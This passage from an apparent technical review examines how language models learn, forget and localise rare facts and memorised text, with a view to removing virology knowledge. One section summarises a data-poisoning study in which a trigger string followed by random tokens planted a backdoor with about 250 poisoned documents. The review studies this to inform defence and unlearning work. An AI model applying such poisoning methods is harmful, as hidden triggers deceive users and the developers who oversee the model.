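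Smith and colleagues explain the curve by superposition. In their account, each fact has a signal that grows with its frequency, interference from other facts creates noise, and larger models have less noise. This would support the sharing argument, because interference from other facts would be what prevents the model from learning a rare one. But they claim only that their data are consistent with this account, and a model that kept forgetting rare facts during training could produce a similar curve.

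### Gains at each exposure, losses in between

*How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2024) documents this kind of forgetting. The team resumed training OLMo, an open model, from saved intermediate versions and inserted passages about invented subjects, such as the fortieth government of Mars, into the ordinary training text. Some passages appeared ten times, once every 100 steps, either word for word or in a new paraphrase each time, while others appeared only once. After every step, the team measured the log probability the model gave to phrases that completed the facts.

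The log probability jumped after each exposure and then sank while the model trained on other text. With repeated exposures, each jump started from a higher level than the last, so the gains accumulated. If *R*(*t*) is the fraction of the total gain that remains *t* steps after the last peak, then

*R*(*t₂*) − *R*(*t₁*) ≈ −*a* log(*t₂*/*t₁*)

so the model loses as much between steps 10 and 100 as between steps 100 and 1,000. For exact sentences in the version with 7 billion parameters, resumed after about 500 billion tokens of training, *a* was 0.25 after identical repetitions and 0.21 after paraphrases. Identical repetition produced larger jumps but faster forgetting, and after 2,000 steps the two had reached similar levels.

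If a model loses everything it gained from one exposure to a fact before the next, the gains never accumulate, however long training lasts. Chang and colleagues call the longest interval between exposures that still allows accumulation the learnability threshold. In a run as long as that of *Deep Ignorance*, a fact with three exposures would come up about once every 40,000 steps. That interval is far longer than the period over which Chang and colleagues observed forgetting, so any estimate of whether some of the gain would survive is an extrapolation.

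The threshold also depends on how developers train the model. Cutting the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128 made the model learn more from each exposure to a fact but forget it faster, and the estimated number of tokens before it completely forgot the fact fell by a factor of dozens. Increasing model size from 1 to 7 billion parameters also raised the gain per exposure, but starting from a later stage of training did not.

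These results count against the third premise of the dedication argument, that later training leaves rare material intact. The model lost the facts about Mars within a few hundred steps of training on ordinary web text. However, the passages were in normal English, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same would happen to a random string, which has much less in common with later training text.

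### Rare facts learned and common facts forgotten

A fact's frequency doesn't fully determine whether a model knows it. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on English Wikipedia alone, after labelling every mention of a person, place or thing, including indirect ones such as "the team". This let them count how often a fact's subject and answer appeared in the same chunk of text during any stretch of training. They tested the largest model every 20,000 training steps and noted which answers had changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

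The model newly learned about 8% of the facts that had appeared 1 to 10 times in a stretch of training, and forgot 5.2% of those that had appeared more than 1,000 times. It still did better on common facts overall, but both learning and forgetting became more frequent as facts became more common. Each count covers only one stretch, so a fact in the rarest group may have appeared more than 10 times over the whole run.

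"Forgotten" here means that the model's top answer changed. The model may still rank the correct answer a close second, so the result doesn't show that its parameters no longer store the fact. Wording may explain some of the failures. Among very common facts, those the model got right had appeared more often with both names written out, rather than with a pronoun or nickname. The model learned most in the last 20,000 training steps, when the step size was smallest. Chang and colleagues likewise found that forgetting was slower late in training and attributed this to the smaller step size.

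Gottesman and colleagues found that extra size helped with common facts but made little difference for facts that appeared in fewer than 100 chunks. This seems to conflict with Smith and colleagues' finding that larger models recalled more obscure papers, but 1 billion parameters is at the bottom of the range they tested. At that size, their formula predicts a score of only 0.08, even for a topic with a million works.

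### The same fact in several languages

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested OLMo on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. They measured exposure to each fact by counting the training documents that contained both its subject and its object. Across languages, the probability of a correct answer rose almost linearly with the logarithm of this count (correlation 0.93). Most of the learning happened early in training. In English, accuracy was about 80% after 50,000 of the 400,000 steps and barely improved after that.

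For each language, the team looked for the number of documents that best separated the facts the model knew from those it didn't. This cut-off was 108 documents in English, 502 in Chinese and 3,485 in Arabic, and each cut-off correctly classified between 75% and 83% of the facts in its language. The model still got 209 Arabic facts right that fell below the Arabic cut-off, so the cut-off is not a minimum.

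Many of the rare Arabic facts that the model got right had common English counterparts. The model's internal states for the Arabic and English versions of these facts were also more alike than for rare facts it got wrong, which suggests that it was drawing on what it had learned in English. If so, a fact that is rare in Arabic uses capacity that also serves English, and cutting it out of the model would probably damage the English version too. Part of the effect could be good guessing, though, since the successes were concentrated in questions with few possible answers, such as which continent a place is on.

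### A critical share and a constant count

Unlike these studies, *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found a sharp limit below which models learn almost nothing. The researchers mixed invented biographies, each with five random attributes such as a birth date and an employer, into ordinary web text. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 320,000 biographies, recalled almost none of the attributes when the biographies made up 10% to 25% of the training text. Above 30%, recall rose steadily. A model with 410 million parameters, trained on four times as many biographies, recalled almost none of the attributes when the share was 30%, but 80% of them when it was 40%.

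Longer training hardly helped. Gu and colleagues trained the smaller model on 512 billion tokens, with biographies making up 20% of the data. Each biography appeared about 3,000 times, but recall was still close to zero. The model had enough capacity to store the biographies. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, it could hold 140 million bits, or about 87 for each of the 1.6 million attributes, and a birth date needs only about 16.

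Gu and colleagues explain the failure by how the model allocates its capacity. Suppose the biographies have share *r*, each fact has frequency *p* within them, and the model's capacity is *M* bits. Using one more bit for a fact lowers the average loss by *rp*. Using it for web text lowers the loss by

(1 − *r*)*AkM*^(−*k*−1)

if the loss on web text falls with capacity as *AM*^(−*k*). The best use of every bit is web text until this second gain drops below the first. The facts then become worth storing, all at about the same point if they are equally frequent. It follows that the lowest frequency a model will learn, *rp*, shrinks as 1/*M*^(*k*+1) when *r* is small.

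A test of this used a set of biographies, some much more common than others, that made up only 1% of the training data. The models learned the common biographies but not the rare ones. The minimum frequency needed for learning was proportional to model size to the power −1.15. Fitting *k* to the loss on web text had predicted an exponent of −1.28.

A small share of the training text doesn't in itself prevent a model from learning facts. Learning depends on how often each fact appears, and the critical share was high in the first experiments because it was divided among so many equally rare facts. Gu and colleagues confirmed this by removing some biographies while holding the biographies' total share of the training text fixed, so that each remaining one appeared more often. The model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing when they kept the full set or 62.5% of it, but recall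 rose to about 40% when they kept a random 56%.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found what looks like the opposite. They planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a specific string. Each poisoned document was the start of a normal document, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens, so that a model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. At every size, the backdoor worked with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100.

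| | Biographies | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| What the model has to learn | 1.6 million unrelated attributes | One response to one trigger |
| Model size | 70 million parameters | 13 billion parameters |
| Share of training tokens | 20% | 0.00016% |
| Exposures | About 3,000 per biography | 250 |
| Result | Almost nothing recalled | The trigger works |

Most of the apparent conflict comes from what each team varied. Souly and colleagues' main experiment increased the training text in proportion to model size. Under Gu and colleagues' law, a larger model can learn less frequent facts, which slightly more than offsets the larger corpus, so the required number of exposures should be proportional to *M*^(−*k*). From 600 million to 13 billion parameters, that number would fall by 37% with the measured exponent and by 58% with the predicted one. Souly and colleagues tried only 100, 250 and 500 documents,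 so they could easily have missed a change of that size.

Gu and colleagues' law still does not fully fit the results of Souly and colleagues, who also trained their two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. For a fixed model size, the law implies that four times as much text requires four times as many exposures. But 250 documents were enough in every case and 100 were never enough, so the requirement changed by a factor of at most 2.5.

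The law may not apply to a backdoor. A single rule takes up little capacity, and the trigger presumably matters little in ordinary text, so training on that text is less likely to overwrite the rule. The poisoned documents, unlike the biographies, are also atypical in this report's sense, so the backdoor could have capacity of its own, but Souly and colleagues measured only the models' behaviour. In another of their experiments, a model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger, and this backdoor faded over at least 1,700 more steps of training on clean text. They leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents.

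Either capacity allocation or forgetting between exposures could explain Gu and colleagues' result. Both would produce a frequency below which longer training is useless. That frequency is lower for larger models, but this fits both explanations, since Chang and colleagues found that larger models gain more from each exposure.

Both accounts imply that the size of the virology domain is a poor guide to which of its facts a model knows. A model can learn facts that are repeated often and miss those that appear in only three papers, and a larger model will learn more of the rare ones. Gu and colleagues warn that a small model's performance on a small domain may not predict a larger model's. An experimenter who finds no virology knowledge to remove from a small model may therefore find plenty in a large one.

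### How the optimizer changes the learning of rare items

The optimizer, the rule that turns a gradient into a change of parameters, affects how quickly a model learns rare items. Most work on large models has used Adam or its variant AdamW. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares Muon, a newer alternative, with plain gradient descent.

One simple memory model that has been studied consists of a single matrix *W* that has to link *K* questions to *K* answers, with question *j* appearing with frequency *pⱼ*. Each question and each answer has its own direction, at right angles to all the others. The gradient is a sum over the links, weighted by how often each question appears, so plain gradient descent takes tiny steps towards rare answers. After *t* steps, the loss on question *j* is roughly 1/(*pⱼt*). A question that is a thousand times rarer therefore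 needs about a thousand times as many steps to reach the same loss.

Muon first splits the gradient into separate directions with a standard decomposition, *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, in which Σ lists the strength of each direction. It then sets all the strengths to one:

*W*(new) = *W*(old) − *ηUV*ᵀ

With Muon, the model learns common and rare items at nearly the same speed. When *η* = 1, the loss on each item is roughly *Ke*⁻ᵗ, regardless of how often the item appears. The proof omits momentum, which Muon uses in practice.

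In a small simulation of this memory, AdamW learned common and rare items unevenly. On images of handwritten digits, with some digits made scarce, Muon was more accurate than AdamW on the scarce digits and about as accurate on the common ones. OLMo, the model in Chang and colleagues' experiments, was trained with AdamW, so the same exposure counts might give different results under Muon.

It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. Li and colleagues trained a language model with about 100 million parameters and found that its loss fell faster with more data under Muon than under plain gradient descent, but they measured loss on all text, not recall of rare facts. Their proof also assumes at least as many dimensions as items, so no two items share a direction. In a model that relies on superposition, stronger updates for rare items could also interfere more with the items that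 overlap them.

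## Whether memorised passages sit in a few neurons

A model that can recite a passage word for word must store it in its parameters. If each such passage occupied a few neurons with no other use, the dedication argument would be right at least for memorised text. Researchers first looked for such neurons in image classifiers, where they could create memorised examples on purpose.

### Wrong labels in image classifiers

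Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023), in *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, trained networks on three standard sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10). Before training, they gave 10% of the images a random wrong label. Nothing in a photograph of a frog suggests the label "truck", so a network that answers "truck" must have memorised that photograph. These examples are atypical in much the same way as a random string.

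Earlier research had placed memorisation in the last few layers of a network. Maini and colleagues tested this on networks that had memorised wrong labels for some of their training images. They reset one layer to its random starting values and retrained only that layer, using only correctly labelled images. For most layers, including the last ones, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, so the other layers must have held enough information to reproduce them.

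They then searched for individual neurons, one image at a time. In most layers of these networks, a "neuron" is a channel, which is one filter applied across the whole image. The search uses gradients to estimate how much each neuron matters to the network's answer for the chosen image, beyond how much it matters for a random batch of other training images. It sets the top neuron to zero and repeats until the answer changes. On CIFAR-10, this took 5.1 neurons on average for a mislabelled image and 15.7 for a correctly labelled one. Removing the neurons for a mislabelled image also did less damage to accuracy on the other training images.

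The critical neurons were scattered over many layers, mostly the same ones for both kinds of image. This may be because the mislabelled images had a large influence on the gradients in every layer. They made up a tenth of the data but contributed about as much to the size of the gradient as all the other images together. For most of the time the network was learning the wrong labels, the two contributions also pointed in nearly opposite directions in every layer.

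The figure of five neurons probably understates how much of the network holds the memory. Everything the network has learned about frogs pushes it towards "frog" for the mislabelled photograph, so a small disturbance may change its prediction even if much of the memory survives. Maini and colleagues also repeated the layer experiments with images that were correctly labelled but unusual for their class. They could retrain any single layer without these images, and the network still classified all of them correctly. Such memories therefore seem even harder to locate in one layer.

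### Putting memories in chosen neurons

Maini and colleagues next changed the training procedure so that they would know in advance where the memories were. Ordinary dropout switches off random neurons at each training step. In their version, example-tied dropout, a fixed fraction of the neurons in each layer is always on. Each training image also has a small set of the remaining neurons, which are on only when the network trains on that image. After training, they ablated all the neurons except those that were always on.

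| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels reproduced before ablation | 100% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Wrong labels reproduced after ablation | 0.1% | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| Estimate for a network that never saw the wrong labels | 0.1% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Accuracy on correctly labelled training images after ablation | 99.2% | 95.8% | 90.8% |
| Accuracy on new images, before and after | 99.0%, 99.3% | 89.5%, 89.6% | 79.3%, 82.7% |

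The third row gives a rough baseline for the necessity test. A network that never saw the wrong labels would reproduce one only if it happened to make the same mistake. If mistakes are spread evenly across the nine wrong classes, this happens at a ninth of the error rate on new images. Ablation brought the networks close to that level, so it removed nearly all of the memorised labels.

The ablation was also fairly specific. Accuracy on new images rose slightly, and most of the supposedly correctly labelled training images that the CIFAR-10 network got wrong after ablation were ambiguous, exceptional or in fact mislabelled. Under Feldman's long-tail argument, these are the images we would expect a network to memorise. The separation weakened when more neurons were always on. In one series of runs, raising the fraction of always-on neurons from 10% to 60% increased the share of wrong labels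 that survived ablation from 2.8% to 6.9%.

A network can therefore keep memories in dedicated neurons with little loss of performance if the training procedure is designed to put them there. Ordinary training may not produce this arrangement, and the text that language models memorise conflicts much less with the rest of what they learn.

### Memorised paragraphs in a language model

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-Neo, an open model with 125 million parameters. They counted a 100-token paragraph as memorised if the model, given the first 50 tokens, produced the other 50 exactly. Of 13,450 paragraphs from the training text, 442 were memorised. The examples they print are mostly boilerplate, such as newsletter sign-up notices and a baseball league's trademark statement. Text of this kind appears on many pages, so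 the model probably saw these paragraphs many times during training. Most of them are in ordinary English.

The team looked for the responsible parameters with an objective that raises the loss on one memorised paragraph while holding the model's output on other paragraphs fixed. They computed the gradient of this objective, then took ten training steps on only the 0.1% of weights where it was largest. This disrupted the memorised paragraphs at least as well as training all the weights, and affected the other paragraphs less. Training a random 0.1% of the weights did not work.

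Changing a small set of weights was enough to stop the recitation, but the paragraph may not have been stored in those weights, since blocking the model's access to a paragraph stored elsewhere would have had the same effect. Stoehr and colleagues describe the memorisation as spread across many layers and components, and they found it hard to remove memorised paragraphs without changing the rest.

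Head 2 in layer 1 stood out among the model's 144 attention heads because it attends mainly to the rarest tokens in a paragraph, such as "Washington", "Subscribe" or "email". Most other heads in that layer attend to punctuation and common words. The correlation between a token's frequency rank and the attention it gets from this head is −0.97. Rare tokens also affect the recitation. In one paragraph, replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the model began generating, caused errors in 45 of the 50 tokens it generated.

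Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may use a paragraph's rare words as a signature for looking up the rest. The head would then work like a library index. The model would need it to recite many paragraphs, so ablating it would be a poor way to delete just one.

### Neurons that switch a memory on

*Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares a model's activations when it recalls an answer with its activations when it works one out. In one task, models learned to add four numbers, except that ten particular number pairs called for a meaningless code word instead of the sum. In the other, the model had to infer a person's colour from a short text, although training had always linked that person's name to a fixed colour. An answer counted as memorised if it was the code word or the fixed colour,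 and as generalised if it followed from the input.

Small changes to the input, such as swapping the first two numbers, sometimes switched a model between memorised and generalised answers. Huang and colleagues collected pairs of inputs that produced this switch and looked for neurons whose average activation differed between the two kinds of answer. These neurons were mostly in the later layers. Shifting their activations turned memorised answers into generalised ones in 66% to 92% of cases, depending on the model and task, and generalised answers into memorised ones in 36% to 68% of cases.

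The result is good evidence that these neurons help switch the model between recall and reasoning, but they may hold none of the memorised content. The search averaged over many memorised items, so it could find only neurons that many items have in common. It does not show where the model stores the ten code words.

In image generators, such a switch can be small. *Finding NeMo* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2024) used 500 prompts for which Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, reproduces images from its training data. The model builds a picture by removing noise step by step. For a memorised prompt, it moves towards the same picture whatever noise it starts from, so the similarity of the first steps from different starting points measures how strongly the model has memorised the picture.

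The method switches off neurons with unusually high or low activations on the prompt until this similarity falls to a normal level. It then switches back on every neuron it can without restoring the memorisation. In most cases only a few neurons remained off, and often only one. One neuron cannot contain a detailed photograph, and Hintersdorf and colleagues explain that the neurons they find trigger the copying, which other parts of the network carry out. Such neurons may well be necessary and specific, but they are not sufficient.

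### Testing localization on planted memories

All these searches are hard to check because nobody knows where the memory is. Comparing one method with another does not help much, because both may be wrong. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, got around this by planting memories in known locations.

They took models trained on text from before 2021 and 156 sentences defining things that became known that year, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. For each sentence, they picked a small random set of MLP neurons and trained only the output weights of those neurons until the model had memorised the sentence almost perfectly. They then scored each localisation method by the fraction of these neurons it identified.

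A second test used passages that models had memorised during normal training. The true location of these passages is unknown, so the researchers ablated the neurons each method selected and checked whether the model lost the target passage but kept other memorised passages. The five methods ranked in the same order on both tests. Hard Concrete, which learns a mask over the neurons using a technique from network pruning, did best. Ablating the 0.5% of neurons it selected made the open model Pythia-6.9B forget an average of 57.7% of the tokens in the target passage.

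In a model of that size, 0.5% is about 2,600 neurons, far more than the five in the image classifiers, and without them the model still reproduced over 40% of the passage. The neurons picked by each method also mattered for other memorised passages. Chang, Thomason and Jia conclude that the methods are promising but that localising a single passage precisely remains difficult. The difficulty could come from the methods, or the passages could really share neurons.

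*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) applies the planting idea to unlearning, on a larger scale. The team further trained two OLMo models, of 1 and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with text about 1,200 invented people. They divided the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights, excluding the input embeddings, the normalisation layers and the last two blocks. Text about a group's members could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text could change all the model's weights. After training, the models could answer questions about many of the invented people, such as what their email addresses were.

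The researchers then used unlearning methods to remove the details of people in three of the groups and recorded which weights changed. They scored each method by the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the target groups changed more than one from elsewhere. Chance would give a score of 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method, SimNPO, scored 0.515. A version of unlearning restricted to the correct weights scored 0.915.

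SimNPO trains a model to give unwanted answers a low probability, and it suppressed the email addresses well, with only a slight loss of general ability. A method can therefore succeed by the usual measures while barely targeting the weights that hold the information. The team next trained the models on other people's details and asked again for the deleted details. More of the email addresses came back after SimNPO than after the informed version. But the two methods were equally good at preventing the recovery of phone and driver's licence numbers, so the link between precision and lasting removal is uncertain.

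*LACUNA* also gives a rough idea of how much room planted memories need. Both models memorised enough for the tests when each group had 5% of the weights, but neither did with 1% or 2%. This is surprising, because even 1% should have provided plenty of storage. One percent of a billion weights is 10 million, which at Allen-Zhu and Li's 2 bits per parameter comes to 100,000 bits for each of the 200 people in a group. A profile has 27 attributes, so it would need only 2,700 bits even at 100 bits per attribute, which is several times what a birth date requires.

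Something other than storage probably set the limit, possibly interference. Ordinary text kept changing the same weights throughout training and could have overwritten what a small set had learned. The type of unit seems to matter less. In early tests, Boglioni and colleagues saw no significant difference when they gave each group whole neurons and attention heads instead of scattered single weights. The 5% limit applies to weights chosen at random, whereas ordinary training can use whichever weights suit the text. The models did memorise more of the profiles when the team let the text change every weight.

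### Ordinary stories and random strings

Image classifiers memorised wrong labels that conflict with the rest of the data, while the language models in these experiments mostly memorised normal text. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) directly tests whether that difference matters. It also proposes a training method of the same name, which adapts example-tied dropout to language models.

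A model with 344 million parameters was trained on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by a language model. In one version of the training data, 100 of the stories appeared 128 times each. In the other, the repeated items were 100 stories with strings of random tokens attached. These also appeared 128 times each, so the amount of repetition was the same, but only the second version contained atypical text. Both versions included 20,000 other stories that appeared once.

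Ghosal and colleagues then tried to remove the memorised items with two of the localization methods from Chang, Thomason and Jia's tests, Hard Concrete and integrated gradients. Integrated gradients estimates each neuron's contribution by adding up gradients while its activation rises in steps from zero to its actual value. The team ablated the top-ranked neurons in each layer, then measured how much the loss rose on the repeated items, to see how well the removal worked, and on new stories, to check for damage.

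Ablation guided by integrated gradients removed the random strings very effectively and did little harm to the model's handling of new stories. It was much less effective at removing the repeated stories and did more damage. Ablation guided by Hard Concrete removed neither kind well and did more damage overall, and again did more when removing the repeated stories. The paper plots these results as curves and does not give the numbers in the text.

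This is the most direct evidence so far that atypical text gets something close to dedicated neurons while ordinary text does not, even at equal exposure. It fits the first premise of the dedication argument, that unusual text produces unusual gradients. The model's progress during training also fits this premise. Its loss on the repeated stories fell together with its loss on new stories, whereas image classifiers usually memorise wrong labels in a separate phase.

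The experiment is limited as evidence about rare material because 100 stories, each repeated 128 times, made up 12,800 of the 32,800 sequences the model read, or 39%. The model learned some of its general knowledge of stories from them, since a model trained without them predicted new stories less well. Some of the damage from ablation may therefore be a loss of this general knowledge. In a corpus of trillions of tokens, a story repeated 128 times would teach a model almost nothing general that it could not learn elsewhere.

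### Why training may prefer shared directions

Ghosal and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for the difference. Their theorem is about a much simpler network, with two layers and no ReLU, so its output is *Wx* for a single matrix *W*. The data consist of many examples that appear once and one that appears repeatedly. Every input has a semantic part, made of features useful for prediction in general, and a noise part, which identifies the individual example. The noise part of the repeated example, *n*, has length 1 and is at right angles to the noise parts of all the others.

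Let *W\** be the smallest matrix that fits the examples seen once, with size measured by the sum of the squared entries. By assumption, it uses only semantic directions. To memorise the repeated example as well, the network has to correct its output for that example by some amount Δ. One way to do this is

*W*(disentangled) = *W\** + Δ*nᵀ*

The added term responds only to the repeated example, so deleting it would remove the memory without changing any other prediction. The alternative, an entangled solution, makes small adjustments to directions that *W\** already uses.

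The proof compares the sizes of the two. Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. According to an earlier result that the proof relies on, gradient flow in this kind of network ends at the smallest matrix that fits all the data. The disentangled solution adds |Δ|² to the size of *W\**. An entangled solution spreads the correction over *r* + 1 directions, where *r* is the number that *W\** uses, and adds at most

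|Δ|²/(*r* + 1) + 2|Δ|(*σ₁* + … + *σᵣ*)/(*r* + 1)

where the *σ* values are the strengths of the directions in *W\**. Suppose that |Δ| is 3, *r* is 8 and every *σ* is below 1/16. The disentangled solution then adds 9, while the entangled one adds less than 1.34. Squaring makes one large change cost more than many small ones. The disentangled solution is therefore not the smallest, and gradient flow does not end there.

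The proof requires the correction to be larger than 1 and at right angles to the outputs that *W\** produces. It also requires *W\** to use more than two directions, each with a strength below 1/(2*r*). Training must use squared error, with the second layer starting at zero and the first layer's directions starting at right angles to one another.

The theorem's most important condition is that an entangled solution exists, meaning that small adjustments to shared directions can add up to the full correction for the repeated example while keeping every other prediction correct. This is plausible for a story, which activates many of the features that other stories use, but much less plausible for a random string. The theorem covers only natural sequences, so it agrees with the experiment partly because it assumes the difference between the two kinds of text.

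The theorem shows that gradient flow does not reach the perfectly separate solution, but it does not determine how much of the memory ends up in shared directions. A network that stored most of the memory in the noise direction and a little elsewhere would satisfy the theorem, and deleting the noise direction would then remove most of the memory.

### Directions that few examples use

Ablating whole neurons is a blunt test if one neuron contributes to many directions. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, divide up the weights differently. They write each weight matrix as a sum of components,

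*W* = Σ *cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ*

where each component reads one input direction *vⱼ* and writes to one output direction *uᵢ*. They rank the components by curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises when a weight moves away from its trained value. To a good approximation, the curvature of a component is *λᵢμⱼ*. Here *μⱼ* measures how strongly text activates the input direction, and *λᵢ* measures how sensitive the loss is to the output direction. Merullo and colleagues estimate both from about 20 million tokens of training text.

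For a single memorised passage, curvature tends to be high, because a small change to certain weights stops the model from reproducing the exact wording. But the sensitive directions differ between passages, so averaging over a large body of text leaves high curvature only in directions that many inputs use. Low average curvature therefore suggests that few inputs need a component.

The team edited three of the 32 layers of an OLMo model with 7 billion parameters. They kept the components with the highest curvature, up to 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. Before the edit, the model could recite 99.9% of a set of memorised training passages exactly; afterwards, it could recite 3.4%. For a set of famous quotations, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The loss on ordinary text rose noticeably, by about 0.18 per token.

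For comparison, Merullo and colleagues used BalancedSubnet, a method that uses examples of memorised passages to learn which individual parameters to delete. It cut exact recitation of similar passages to 6%, but the model could still recite 60% of the quotations. This is modest evidence of specificity, since parameters crucial for one set of memorised texts were not crucial for much of another. However, the quotations were an easier test because the model had to produce only their last eight tokens.

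The curvature edit affected other abilities very unevenly.

| What the test requires | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic and other mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same correct steps as the original but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. On a harder benchmark, its mathematics score fell from 23.4% to 15.8%, while its computer science score stayed at about 26%. Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic depends on narrowly used directions, but they could not tell whether this is because the model has memorised many sums or because exact calculation needs specialised machinery.

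The low-curvature components are also active on ordinary text, so they are not a separate store for memorised text. In one layer, the half of the input directions with the lowest curvature were about 23% more active on memorised passages than on other text. Merullo and colleagues also expect that further training would bring back some of the deleted memories, as it does after other methods of this kind.

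These results may be compatible with the stories experiment, in which Ghosal and colleagues found that memorised stories share neurons with general language ability. The stories could still occupy their own directions within those neurons, just as two features in a toy model can share a dimension but have separate columns in *W*. Deleting components would then harm language less than deleting neurons. However, the two teams used different models and different memorised texts, and nobody has run both methods on the same model.

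The edited model did nearly as well as before on common types of fact, such as a country's largest city or a band's lead singer, but its accuracy fell by 78% on the rarest type, a company's chief executive. Rare facts therefore seem to depend more than common ones on components that few inputs use. The ranking by frequency is approximate, because it comes from an earlier OLMo model trained on different data.

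That supports the dedication argument for rare facts as a class, but the edit cannot target particular ones. It damages recall of company executives, sums and quotations together. If a developer used it to remove a model's knowledge of virology, the model would also lose rare facts from every other subject, while virology's central, often repeated facts would be among the most likely to survive.

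## Which neurons serve rare words and rare facts

To remove a model's knowledge of virology without losing rare facts about other subjects, a developer would need units that serve particular rare items. Researchers have looked for individual neurons that serve rare words or single facts.

### Neurons with an unusual effect on rare tokens

Liu, Wang and Li (2025), in *Emergent Specialization*, searched the last MLP layer of Pythia, a family of small open models. They held one neuron at a time at its average activation *āᵢ*, which changes the model's internal state by (*āᵢ* − *aᵢ*)*vᵢ*, and measured the effect on rare tokens:

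influence of neuron *i* = average of |loss with neuron *i* held fixed − normal loss|

The formula ignores the sign of the change, so a neuron can score highly by making rare tokens either more or less likely.

The neurons of the 410-million-parameter model fall into three regions when ranked by influence and plotted on logarithmic scales. The top 1.7%, or about 70 of the layer's 4,096 neurons, form what the team calls a plateau. The next 11% or so follow a power law, with influence falling as a fixed power of rank. The remaining 87% have almost no influence. Despite the name, influence declines within the plateau about as steeply as in the power-law region, but from a higher level than the power law predicts. The plateau was absent early in training and grew as training went on.

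Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, found that neurons' influence on common tokens in GPT-2 XL and Pythia falls without a plateau, roughly as rank to the power −1.84, so a neuron at twice the rank has less than a third of the influence. For rare tokens, the top 15 to 20 neurons have much more influence than such a power law would predict. Liu interprets these neurons as extra capacity that the model uses for rare tokens.

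In *Distributed Specialization* (2025), Liu, Wang and Li saw the same pattern in five models with 774 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The plateau held about 1% of the neurons. Its size varies several-fold between the papers, perhaps because they define "rare" differently. *Emergent Specialization* uses English words in the less frequent half of the vocabulary, while *Distributed Specialization* uses the bottom 15%, after excluding the rarest tokens because they gave inconsistent results.

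### The tests for clusters and special routes

Both later papers test whether the plateau neurons form clusters and whether particular attention heads feed them, and report finding neither. These patterns might appear if rare tokens had a module of their own, much as a mixture-of-experts model routes each token to chosen blocks.

The researchers tested for clustering by linking neurons whose activations vary together and computing the network's modularity, which is high when a network splits into separate groups. The papers call this spatial organisation, but the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. In *No Clustering, No Routing*, plateau neurons scored 0.03 to 0.11, about the same as random neurons. In *Distributed Specialization*, they scored 0.27 to 0.39, against 0.15 to 0.19 for random neurons. Plateau neurons scored higher in all five models, though the difference was statistically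 significant in only one. If there were no real difference and the models were independent, plateau neurons would score higher in all five one time in 32. The evidence against clustering is therefore weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests.

A more basic problem with the test is that its networks contain only plateau neurons, so modularity measures whether the plateau splits into smaller groups. A module for rare tokens would probably be a single tight group, which would score low. *Emergent Specialization* found that the plateau neurons do tend to be active together, with an average similarity between their activations of 0.41, compared with 0.03 for random neurons.

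The routing test is more convincing. Attention patterns for rare and common tokens were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.89. Ablating the most influential head lowered the activation of the plateau neurons by about 8%, compared with about 7% for a random head and 42% to 45% for all the heads in a layer. However, *Distributed Specialization* examined only the last two layers, so it would have missed a head like the one Stoehr and colleagues found in layer 1 of GPT-Neo, which attends mainly to rare tokens. The two papers also give identical figures for the attention comparison, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

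### What "distributed specialization" amounts to

The papers describe "distributed specialization", in which certain neurons specialise in rare tokens but are scattered across the layer, and the model reaches them through the same attention heads as everything else. This leaves open whether rare domains get dedicated or shared capacity, because scattered neurons can still be dedicated.

As evidence of necessity, the experiments show that single plateau neurons affect the loss on rare tokens, but not how much performance the model would lose without the whole group. It is also uncertain whether these neurons are specific to rare tokens. Common tokens have no plateau, so no neurons stand out as strongly for them, but the rare-token neurons could still matter for common tokens. Ablating the whole plateau and measuring the loss on common tokens would test this directly. None of the three papers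 tests whether the plateau neurons are sufficient.

These neurons may not store particular words. *Emergent Specialization* builds on earlier research that found neurons that shift tokens' probabilities according to their frequency. A neuron that made all rare tokens slightly more likely would have a high influence score, and ablating it would affect predictions of rare words in poetry as well as in virology.

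A rare token also differs from a rare topic, since even a virology paper consists mostly of common tokens. The models are old and small by current standards, and all three papers share an author, Jing Liu, so other groups still need to check the results in larger models.

### Neurons for facts and entities

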